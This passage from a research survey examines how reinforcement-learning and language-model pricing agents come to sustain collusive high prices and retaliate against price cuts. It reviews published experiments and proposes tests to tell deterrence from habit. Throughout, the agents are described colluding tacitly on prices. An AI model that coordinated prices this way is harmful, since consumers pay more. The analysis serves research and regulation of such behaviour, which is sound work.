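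In 2020, Calvano and colleagues trained agents with no memory in the standard market. The agents' profits were only slightly above what the coarse price grid alone would produce. The researchers concluded that agents with memory must have learned something more sophisticated when they charge high prices.

However, removing memory changes more than the agent's ability to punish. It also shrinks the agent's table from 3,375 entries to 15. With the usual amount of exploration, random choice alone visits each entry about 17,000 times in the smaller table, compared with about 20 times in the larger one. The memoryless agents may have priced competitively partly because each entry received so much more training.

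Other studies have found high prices among agents without memory. *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024) reports that Q-learning agents in a market divided into customer segments colluded much less when they could remember the last period's prices. In the 2023 experiments, whether memoryless agents priced competitively depended on how they explored.

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, explain how such prices can last. In the games they study, the firm with the lower price takes the whole market, and each agent stores one value for each price. They prove that if the agents keep exploring at a very low rate, only the Nash price survives in the long run. But in their simulations, the time needed to reach that price grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises.

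The delay comes from the way Q-learning values a price that the agent rarely charges. Suppose that an agent's usual price is worth 6.75 in total, and it tries another price that earns 0.20 this period. The update moves that price's stored value toward

0.20 + 0.95 × 6.75 = 6.61,

although charging it forever would be worth only 4.00. The stored value is too high because it assumes that the agent will go straight back to its usual price.

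The agents therefore overvalue low prices. They undercut each other, earn less than they expected, and jump back to higher prices. Each round of undercutting corrects some of the inflated values, but further exploration inflates them again. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one agent from exploring unprofitable prices, the market reached the Nash price in a reasonable time.

### Agents that remember only their own price

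Eschenbaum and colleagues trained some agents to see only their own last price. These agents had 400 table entries, compared with 8,000 for agents that saw both prices. Some of them kept high prices with new partners (see the section on unresponsive rivals), mainly in markets with higher costs. In those markets, the Nash price lies in the upper part of the price grid and random pricing earns less than the Nash profit, so the high prices are unlikely to be left over from early experiments with a grid that mostly contains high prices.

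The researchers argue that a smaller table prevents an agent from fitting its policy too closely to one partner. The restricted agents did worse when they kept learning with their new partners than when their policies stayed frozen. This fits the view that their high prices depended on missed opportunities, which further learning can uncover.

### What a missing detail does to retaliation

In the 2025 demand-shock study, Ye's agents remembered the last pair of prices but not whether demand had been high or low at the time. This makes it harder to learn prices that follow demand. If both firms normally charge 2 when demand is low and 4 when it is high, each agent has to learn that both pairs are normal and respond correctly to each. If both always charge 3, each agent has only one normal pair to learn.

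When the agents could also remember past demand, most sessions at high discount factors had higher prices in periods of high demand. The simplest outcomes had one pair of prices for each level of demand. Those in which prices rose with demand made up 24.2% of all sessions, and those with constant prices made up 2.3%.

The extra memory is a more likely cause of the change than longer exploration. The agents with more memory also explored for four times as long, but in the original design, longer exploration made constant prices more common.

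An agent that remembers only one period can also miss a deviation. In the sessions where firms charged less when demand was high, normal pricing almost always included some high-demand periods in which both firms charged 0.5, which is also the natural punishment in this market. An agent that sees a pair of low prices therefore cannot tell a price war from normal pricing, and it may end the punishment too soon. Ye uses this to explain why forced cuts were often profitable in these sessions.

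In another variation, only one agent could see the current level of demand. At a discount factor of 0.76, each agent's average profit was 1.92, compared with 3.38 when both could see demand and 3.63 when neither could. Ye attributes the lower profits to the uninformed agent treating the other's normal price changes as deviations and retaliating. In effect, the missing information created false records of price cuts. The profits fit this account, but confirming it would require testing the uninformed agent's responses.

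### Replacing a language model's plans

Language model agents carry their plans and insights from one period to the next as text, so an experimenter can edit them directly. Fish and colleagues did this with the GPT-4 agents described at the start. They had run the market 21 times with each of two prompts. The profit prompt told the agent not to undermine profitability, and the sales prompt pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The profit prompt led to higher prices.

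The agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. By a standard similarity measure, 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. The researchers picked three of the clearest examples. They reset each run to an early period, replaced one agent's plans with one of these sentences, erased its insights and let it set a new price. Three sentences, 42 runs, two agents per run and 12 starting points (periods 2 to 13) gave 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals.

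They then did the same with four sentences about undercutting. All price changes are in units where production costs 1.

| Inserted plan | Prices set | Average change | With the profit prompt | With the sales prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | 3,024 | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | 4,032 | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

The increase of 0.039 is about 9% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. The experiment had no condition with neutral notes, so losing the old notes could have contributed to either change. That loss cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions, so the content of the notes must have mattered. The evidence is somewhat less precise than it would be with the same number of independent prices, because all the prices come from the same 42 runs.

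The researchers conclude that these agents keep their prices high partly because of concern about price wars. But fewer than 0.3% of the sentences in the agents' own plans mentioned a price war, so the experiment is better evidence that such a plan can raise prices than that it usually does. The researchers suggest that the profit prompt already produces this concern even when the plan doesn't mention price wars, which would explain why the inserted sentences had less effect under that prompt.

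### Prediction or suggestion?

An agent that predicts its rival's reactions and one that simply follows suggestions would both raise their prices after reading that a cut could start a price war. Each of the three sentences advised against cutting the price and gave a price war as the reason, so the advice alone could have produced the effect. A written plan can also contain a fixed rule for conditioned retaliation. For example, one of the undercutting sentences told the agent to keep undercutting aggressively when the competitor's price drops.

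Different notes could separate these possibilities:

- "Avoid cutting our price." This gives advice without a prediction.
- "If we cut our price, the competitor will start a price war." This gives a prediction without advice.
- "The competitor will never start a price war, whatever we charge." This mentions a price war but predicts no response.
- "The competitor's prices do not depend on ours." This predicts no response without mentioning a price war.

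If the words "price war" alone raise prices, the second and third notes should have similar effects. If the agent uses the prediction, the second note should raise its price, while the third and fourth should lower it. In the earlier example with a rival at 1.93, the two predictions lead to prices 0.27 apart, about seven times the effect of the original sentences.

The experimenter should insert these notes later in the run, once the agent has seen enough prices and sales to judge how customers respond. In periods 2 to 13 it has little other evidence, so almost any advice might sway it. In some runs, the record should also contradict the note. An agent that has watched its rival ignore 20 price cuts should give little weight to a note predicting a price war.

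These notes test why an agent avoids starting a price war. To test why it retaliates, the experimenter would insert a note just after the rival cuts its price. One note could state that the rival will return to 1.93 next period whatever the agent does, and another that the rival will keep undercutting unless the agent responds with a very low price. Only the second note gives an agent with an opponent model a reason to charge 1.47 instead of 1.66.

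### How strongly the agents follow a rival's price

Fish and colleagues also estimated how the agents responded to each other in ordinary play. Using periods 101 to 300, they fitted the equation

price = constant + a × own last price + b × rival's last price,

with a separate constant for each firm in each run and 2,100 observations per prompt. With the profit prompt, a was 0.484 and b was 0.103. With the sales prompt, a was 0.280 and b was 0.022, and the evidence that this last figure differs from zero was weak.

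They describe the pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments, but the responses are small. With the profit prompt, if the rival cuts its price by 0.10 for one period, the agent lowers its own by about 0.010 in the next period and 0.005 in the one after. If the rival's cut is permanent, the agent's price eventually falls by 0.103/(1 − 0.484) × 0.10, or about 0.020. A firm that maximizes only current profit would lower its price by 0.036 to 0.044. The estimates therefore show no sign of costly retaliation, although an average over mostly ordinary price changes could hide a harsh response to a rare deep cut.

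Agents can also follow each other's prices without keeping them high. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the market experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The two firms' average prices were close in most runs, which Garra takes as a sign that the agents tracked each other. But prices were much lower than with GPT-4. They were above the Nash price in 76% of runs with the profit prompt and only 29% with the sales prompt.

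### Following beliefs through a reasoning trace

Newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they act, and an experimenter can check what the model would predict at each point in that chain. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a study led by Chaipat Tirapongprasert with co-authors Das and Dube, did this in 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played 50 games against each of five scripted opponents: always cooperate, always defect, random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt included the last ten rounds and stated a 70% chance that the game would continue.

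The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model, in multiple-choice form, which kind of opponent it faced and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer. The answer about the opponent usually settled first, at a median of 29% of the way through the reasoning against the constant defector, 40% against the constant cooperator and 88% against tit-for-tat. The choice of action settled at a median of 98%. For all five opponents, changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the action better than the reverse.

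We would expect this order if the model first identifies its opponent and then chooses a reply. But the question listed the possible opponents, which the game prompt never did. The answers show what the model could infer when asked, though it may not have used that inference to choose its move.

| Opponent | Identified correctly after reasoning | Probability of the best action before reasoning | Probability of the best action after reasoning |
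|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The model rarely identified the random opponent but still did well against it, because defecting is the best reply and the model tended to defect when uncertain. Tit-for-tat is a more revealing test because the best reply is to cooperate, which the model did when it identified the opponent, but it tended to defect otherwise. Reasoning made its choices worse on average. In 95% of the rounds where its final identification was wrong, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the same chain of reasoning.

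Some of these mistakes were unavoidable. After ten rounds in which both players defected, the record looks the same whether the opponent always defects, plays tit-for-tat or is a grim trigger that the model set off earlier. A planner could still test the opponent by cooperating once. If the game has a 70% chance of continuing after each round, this test loses about 1 point in total against an opponent that keeps defecting and gains about 3.6 against tit-for-tat, so it is worthwhile if the planner thinks tit-for-tat is more than about 22% likely. The model instead defected more as the games went on. The short record explains why it misjudged the opponent, but not why it so seldom ran this test.

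Das and Dube also removed sentences from the reasoning one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's predictions of the words in later sentences. In one game against the constant cooperator, removing the sentence that noted the opponent's steady cooperation changed the predictions for the sentences where the model decided what kind of opponent it faced. Because the later text stayed fixed, these tests show that some sentences depend on others, but not that the model would have made a different move.

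The researchers then looked for words that the model's internal activity pointed to, whether or not the model later wrote them. Among these, words about punishment were not a reliable sign that the model expected a reaction, because they appeared most often against the random opponent, which never responds to the model's moves. They did appear less often against the constant cooperator and the constant defector than against tit-for-tat and grim trigger, as one would expect if they reflected predictions of retaliation.

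In a pricing version of this experiment, the experimenter could stop after each sentence of the agent's reasoning and ask what the rival will charge next period if the agent charges 1.93 now, and what it will charge if the agent charges 1.66. The gap between the two answers measures how strongly the agent expects the rival to react. The experimenter could then replace the sentence where that gap appears with one stating the opposite, and let the agent finish its reasoning and set a price.

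## Which results support which explanation

An agent with a habit tied to the right cue could pass any one of these tests. For example, it may have learned not to punish a scripted rival without having learned anything about markets that are about to close. An experimenter can detect such habits more easily by varying three conditions together: whether the rival can respond to a low price, whether the rival can see it, and whether the agent values later profits. A low price can deter the rival only if all three conditions hold, so an agent that retaliates only to deter should give up profit in that combination and in none of the other seven.

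### Three conditions in one market

Suppose both firms have been charging 1.93 and the rival has just charged 1.66 for one period. Two periods remain. The experimenter tells the agent that the rival will charge 1.93 in the first of them whatever happens, and then describes the last period in one of eight ways, by combining three choices:

- A responsive rival will charge 1.93 in the last period if its data show that the agent charged 1.47 or less in the period before, and 1.66 otherwise. An unresponsive rival will charge 1.66 whatever the data show.
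- The agent's profit in the last period counts for 95% of its value, or for nothing.
- The rival's data show the agent's real price, or they show 1.93 whatever the agent charged.

The rival uses no other data, so it cannot work out the agent's price from its own sales.

With the rival at 1.93, the agent earns the most in the next period, 0.4140, by charging 1.66. Punishing the rival by charging 1.47 earns 0.3661, which is 0.0479, or about 12%, less. In the last period, the agent can earn 0.4140 if the rival charges 1.93 but only 0.3040 if the rival charges 1.66. Punishing therefore costs 0.0479 now and gains 0.95 × 0.1100 = 0.1045 later when all three conditions hold, but gains nothing in the other seven cells.

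The table shows whether each kind of agent should charge 1.47.

| Rival responds | Future counts | Rival sees the price | Reaction forecast | Conditioned retaliation | Price forecast only | Continued learning, first try | Continued learning, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
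| No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

An agent that merely drifts back to its usual prices should behave the same way in all eight cells, as should an agent with conditioned retaliation, so other tests, such as forced price rises, are needed to tell them apart. A trial-and-error learner that can distinguish the cells and practices each one ends up with the same answers as an agent that forecasts reactions, so only their first responses differ.

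The test does not work on a frozen Q-learning table, because the table's only input is the last pair of prices, which is the same in every cell. The design suits language models and planning programs. To keep the cells comparable, the experimenter can copy one running market eight times and change only the description. Tran and Yu used such copies, with identical histories and random draws, for their forced price cuts. When they changed nothing, copies of models they ran themselves gave the same answer in 94 to 98% of calls, compared with only 23 to 45% for models they reached through OpenAI's interface. The lower agreement adds noise but does not favor either answer.

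### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures below are invented. They show the average profit that four imaginary agents give up in each cell, as a percentage of the most they could have earned that period.

| Rival responds, future counts, rival sees | Deters | Follows a fixed rule | Has three separate habits | Deters and likes to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
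| Yes, yes, no | 1 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Yes, no, yes | 0 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| No, yes, yes | 1 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Yes, no, no | 0 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 1 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| No, no, yes | 0 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| No, no, no | 0 | 11 | 2 | 4 |

The third agent has learned to punish somewhat less whenever it reads that a rival is unresponsive, that the future does not count, or that its price is hidden. An experimenter who looked at one condition at a time would find it similar to the agent that deters. Making the rival responsive raises the sacrifice by 2 points for the third agent and by 2.5 for the agent that deters, averaged over the other conditions.

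The difference appears when the experimenter calculates how much of the sacrifice depends on all three conditions holding at once:

(all three) − (sum of the cells with two) + (sum of the cells with one) − (none)

The agent that deters scores 11 − 2 + 1 − 0 = 10. The agent with three habits scores 11 − 24 + 15 − 2 = 0, and the fixed rule also scores 0. The last agent scores 6 because part of its retaliation is meant to deter and part continues regardless.

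Random variation matters more here than in a comparison of two cells, because the formula combines eight averages. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 6 points, 50 runs per cell would give the result a standard error of 6 × √(8/50) = 2.4. The first agent's score of 10 would then be easy to detect, but the last agent's score of 6 would be barely detectable.

### Retaliation that persists

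An agent that gives up profit to punish a rival it knows cannot respond is not acting only to deter. It may be retaliating out of habit, or it may want to punish. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared language models with people in games where a player could pay to punish an unequal split. The models punished more often than people did and were less sensitive to the cost. They punished far more when a split went from 15–15 to 16–14, but hardly more as it became still more unequal.

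A pricing agent might keep up a pointless price war because it treats undercutting as unfair. To test for this, the experimenter could guarantee the rival a fixed income. The low price would then cost the agent as much as before but no longer hurt the rival. An agent that prices low to make the rival lose money should stop, while an agent following a rule triggered by the rival's last price should continue.

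### Retaliation that fades

Slow fading suggests that the agent is learning from its losses, but a planner's punishment can also fade if the planner starts with the wrong belief. Suppose a planner is 90% sure that its rival is responsive, and expects a responsive rival to react to a punishment 80% of the time. With the payoffs above, punishing is worthwhile if the planner's belief that the rival is responsive is above 0.0479/(0.8 × 0.1045), or about 57%. One unanswered punishment lowers that belief from 90% to 64%, and a second lowers it to 26%, so the planner should punish twice and then stop.

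The agent's behavior in a situation it has not practiced is better evidence. Once the agent has stopped retaliating against cuts to 1.66, the experimenter can force a cut to 1.58. A planner whose model predicts that this rival never responds has no reason to punish the new cut. A Q-learning agent stores the new pair of prices as a separate state, so it will probably retaliate again and have to unlearn that response too. A neural network's behavior would probably fall between these two.

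### Retaliation that stops when the agent is told

If the agent stops punishing in the first period after it learns that the rival cannot respond, it cannot have learned to stop from losing money during the test. This makes the result the strongest of the simple ones in support of opponent modeling. But the agent may be reacting to the wording, so the experimenter should send a second message saying that the rival responds after all. An agent that models its rival should then start retaliating again, while one that simply becomes cautious when it reads about scripts would have no reason to.

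Even a reversible effect meets only the belief criterion that Heyes and Dickinson set for animals. To test the desire criterion, the experimenter also has to change the weight on future profit.

### Correct behavior only where the agent trained

An agent that retaliates appropriately in familiar conditions but fails elsewhere has most likely learned a rule for those conditions. Tran and Yu deliberately produced such a case. Their models almost never tried the deep price war that would have deterred an undercutting rival, so the researchers replaced one in ten of the models' responses to a price cut with a price war and updated the models as if they had chosen it. In all four training runs, the main model learned to wage the war, doing so in 30 to 58% of its own responses to cuts. It did not learn this if the researchers instead forced the same low price when the rival had not cut.

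When the researchers paired each trained model with a copy of itself, the copies settled on a price near twice their cost, which the scripted rival had never charged. In three of the four runs, they fought price wars only in situations like those where the researchers had forced one, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session. When the researchers cut 10% from the copies' own usual price, the copies matched the cut once, and the cut was profitable. In the fourth run, the copies also fought price wars at the new price, and every cut the researchers tried against them lost money. That model had learned a broader rule, but the test does not show that it was reasoning about consequences, because the test changed only the price and not whether a price war would work.

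### Correct behavior in new combinations

Leaving some of the eight cells out of training is too easy a test, because an agent could learn the rule "punish unless something in the description makes it pointless" from four cells, and that rule gives the right answer in all eight. A harder test would use cases where the right answer can be determined only from two facts together.

One way is to delay the rival's response. Suppose each period's profit counts 70% as much as the previous period's, and the rival charges 1.93 until its response is due. If the response comes two periods after the punishment, it is worth 0.7² × 0.1100 = 0.054, more than the 0.048 that punishing costs. If it comes after three periods, it is worth only 0.038. The agent should punish in the first case but not in the second, although in both the rival sees the price, responds to it and affects profits that the agent values.

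Another way is to change how severe the punishment has to be. If the rival reacts to any price of 1.54 or less, the agent should charge 1.54 and give up 0.018. An agent that has learned to punish at 1.47 would waste another 0.030.

An agent that gets many such cases right on the first try, with numbers the experimenter drew after training ended, is choosing based on predicted results. But the experimenter has told it how the rival behaves, so a separate test is needed to show whether it can work out a rival's behavior from a record of prices.

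### Wrong choices from poor information

An agent may fail these tests because it reasons from a false prediction, not because it cannot reason. The experimenter can check by asking the agent what the rival will charge in the last period if the agent charges 1.47 now and if it charges 1.66. An agent that expects 1.93 and 1.66, respectively, from an unresponsive rival has misunderstood the description, but its decision to punish follows from what it believes. An agent that correctly expects 1.66 either way and still punishes has the information but does not use it to maximize profit. The agent's answers are helpful but not decisive, because the rock-paper-scissors experiments showed that a model's stated predictions can differ from whatever guides its moves.

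An agent may also fail to respond with a price war simply because it rarely tried one in training. In each of nine training runs without forced price wars, Tran and Yu's main model tried the price war that deters cuts only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cut. Tabular Q-learning agents, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs when they had 30 times as much experience as the main model, but in only one of 50 when they had the same amount.

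Success is ambiguous too, because a narrow rule can imitate any single correct pattern. An experimenter needs several results from the same agent before concluding that it reasons about consequences. The agent should retaliate at a cost when doing so is profitable, stop at its first opportunity when any one of the three conditions fails, and choose correctly when it has to combine new facts. If it retaliates correctly in some cells but not others, the agent's predictions should explain the errors.

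### Could a large enough table pass every test?

A lookup table of right answers could pass any finite set of tests, so behavior alone can never exclude one. But the last test has 3,000 versions for each pair of past prices (15 possible trigger prices × 20 discount factors × 10 delays), and 675,000 across all 225 pairs. If the experimenter picks cases at random after training, a table filled by trial and error will have no useful entry for most of them. This argument is weaker for language models, since nobody can easily check what their training text contained.

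Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give a more formal reply in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that if an agent can pursue many different goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and succeeds nearly as often as possible, an observer can recover a model of its environment from its choices alone, however the agent works inside. The observer offers the agent two goals and infers from its choice which one it is more likely to achieve.

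Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, and P̂ the observer's estimate. If the agent handles goals of up to n steps, and its success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction f, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) ).

Suppose a rival responds to a price cut 80% of the time, and f is 0.1. If the agent handles goals of up to 50 steps, the observer can estimate this probability to within about 9 percentage points. With two-step goals, the error can reach 60 points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can learn nothing about these probabilities from an agent's perfect performance on goals it must reach in a single step. So good performance when only current profit counts does not show that an agent has an opponent model.

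On this account, a table that passed enough varied tests would contain the same information as a model. The theorem does not show that the agent uses this information to choose its actions. It also assumes a fully observable, unchanging environment. Most pricing agents have a single goal, so the theorem does not apply to them. It comes closer to applying to an agent that can be told to maximize its own profit, minimize its rival's profit, or bring the rival's price to 1.66 within five periods.

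### Is it enough to ask whether play is optimal?

Den Boer and colleagues object to the vocabulary. Algorithms, they write, "are simply doing what they are programmed to do," and a strategy is a human interpretation of what an algorithm produces. They prefer to compare algorithms by the profits they earn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that nothing tempts or deters an algorithm, and that one can still ask clearly, without such words, whether a policy is a best response to its partner.

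This objection is persuasive for a frozen Q-learning table. Its 225 prices are known, and the best-response gap measures how good they are, so saying that the agent "fears" a price war adds nothing.

Optimal play against one rival does not show that an agent will adapt when the rival changes. A grim-trigger table and a planner can both have a gap of zero against a grim-trigger rival, but if the experimenter announces that the rival will now always charge 1.93, only the planner cuts its price. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues make the same point in *Discovering Agents* (2022) with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not be bigger if the pipe were wider.

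A defender of the optimality view could measure performance against many partners instead of one. Den Boer and colleagues similarly argue that a firm would have a reason to use a colluding algorithm only if it also did well against other reasonable algorithms. They suggest that such an algorithm would need a part that colludes, a part that competes and a part that decides between them. It would have to learn how a competitor responds to its prices and account for the possibility that the competitor is interpreting those prices too. This is close to describing an opponent model. If researchers measure optimality across new partners and without retraining, they need the same experiments as researchers who speak of reasons, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about words. Pointing out that an algorithm was programmed to behave as it does doesn't settle the disagreement, because a planner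 also does what its programmers built it to do.

### Do regulators need to know why?

Keppo and colleagues deliberately do not identify how their language models collude. They argue that high prices harm consumers whatever the cause, and that nobody can verify whether human executives coordinate by game theory or by rules of thumb. They say enforcement against people targets "conduct, not cognition," and that measuring outcomes is the only feasible approach at present because language models are opaque.

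A regulator can establish harm without a theory of the agent's reasoning. The comparison with executives is weaker, because experimenters can copy a program eight times and change one fact in each copy, even if they don't understand its internal workings, and nobody can do this with an executive.

Pairs of agents that earn the same profits can also respond differently to price cuts. Tran and Yu trained one model against a rival that copied its last price and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. Each model then played a copy of itself, and both pairs charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit. In the first pair, neither firm responded when the other cut its price by 10%, and the firm that made the cut gained 0.39 of a period's Nash profit. In the second, the partner matched the cut, and the firm that made it lost 0.18. If a regulator delayed the publication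 of prices, the second pair would find it harder to punish cuts, but this wouldn't matter for the first pair because it doesn't punish them.

That difference describes how the agents respond to a price cut but doesn't explain why. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement whatever rule produces it, which is enough for many regulatory purposes. The reason matters when a regulator wants to change behavior by announcement. If it announces fines for high prices starting next month, an agent that chooses by expected results can lower its price before paying any fine, while an agent with a fixed rule will keep pricing as before until someone retrains it.

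### The training process, the policy and the pair

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It reaches its chosen side 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. A mouse that chooses right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the ice changed so that the mouse reached its chosen side only 25% of the time, choosing left would be better. A mouse that learned of the change and switched would count as an agent.

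Whether a pricing program counts as an agent depends on what the researcher treats as part of it. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater has started to cool the room. The thermostat does not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this. Similarly, they regard the process of training a reinforcement learning policy as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

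In Tran and Yu's experiments, models that valued later profits learned to keep their prices near the monopoly level when trained against a rival that copied the last price. Models that valued only current profit undercut the same rival until prices reached the Nash level. Models trained against copies of themselves learned to ignore each other and priced near the Nash level whether or not they valued later profits. Training therefore produced high prices only when the rival responded and the models valued later profits, as deterrence requires. But the trained policy did not respond to price cuts at all, so the system adapts to the consequences of its prices only when retraining is allowed.

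This also clarifies part of the dispute about Q-learning. Much of Calvano and colleagues' evidence for genuine collusion comes from retraining, so it concerns the training process. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested frozen policies, so both groups can be right about what they measured. The retraining results are the relevant ones for a firm that retrains its program every night, because it is using the whole process.

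Kenton and colleagues also describe a test for whether an agent pursues something for itself or only for what it leads to: the experimenter cuts the link to the later result and sees whether the agent still adapts. In the eight-cell design, making the last period's profit worthless means that the rival's future price no longer affects anything the agent should value. An agent that punishes only for profit should then punish responsive and unresponsive rivals equally. An agent that still punishes responsive rivals more apparently wants to change their behavior as an end in itself.

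Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that real deterrence would persist when an agent is paired with new partners, whereas their agents' high prices depended on the particular pairing. But whether a price cut is profitable always depends on both policies, even when one of them is a planner. A rule for punishing cuts, however, is part of a single policy. When Tran and Yu paired a model that matched price cuts with one that did not, forced cuts showed which one enforced the high price.

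Whether a language model has adapted its policy depends on what counts as the policy. The model's parameters are the same in all eight cells. If the policy is the full rule that turns any text into a price, the model has not adapted, because only its input has changed. But if the policy is how the model sets prices in the market it has read about, it can adapt without retraining. Kenton and colleagues accept that such answers depend on which variables a researcher includes.

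Their definition could also cover a simple table with an extra input for the type of rival, since the table's prices would change whenever that input did. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of the definition but also requires that the system can represent how its actions lead to outcomes. A table that stores only a price for each type of rival would not meet that requirement.
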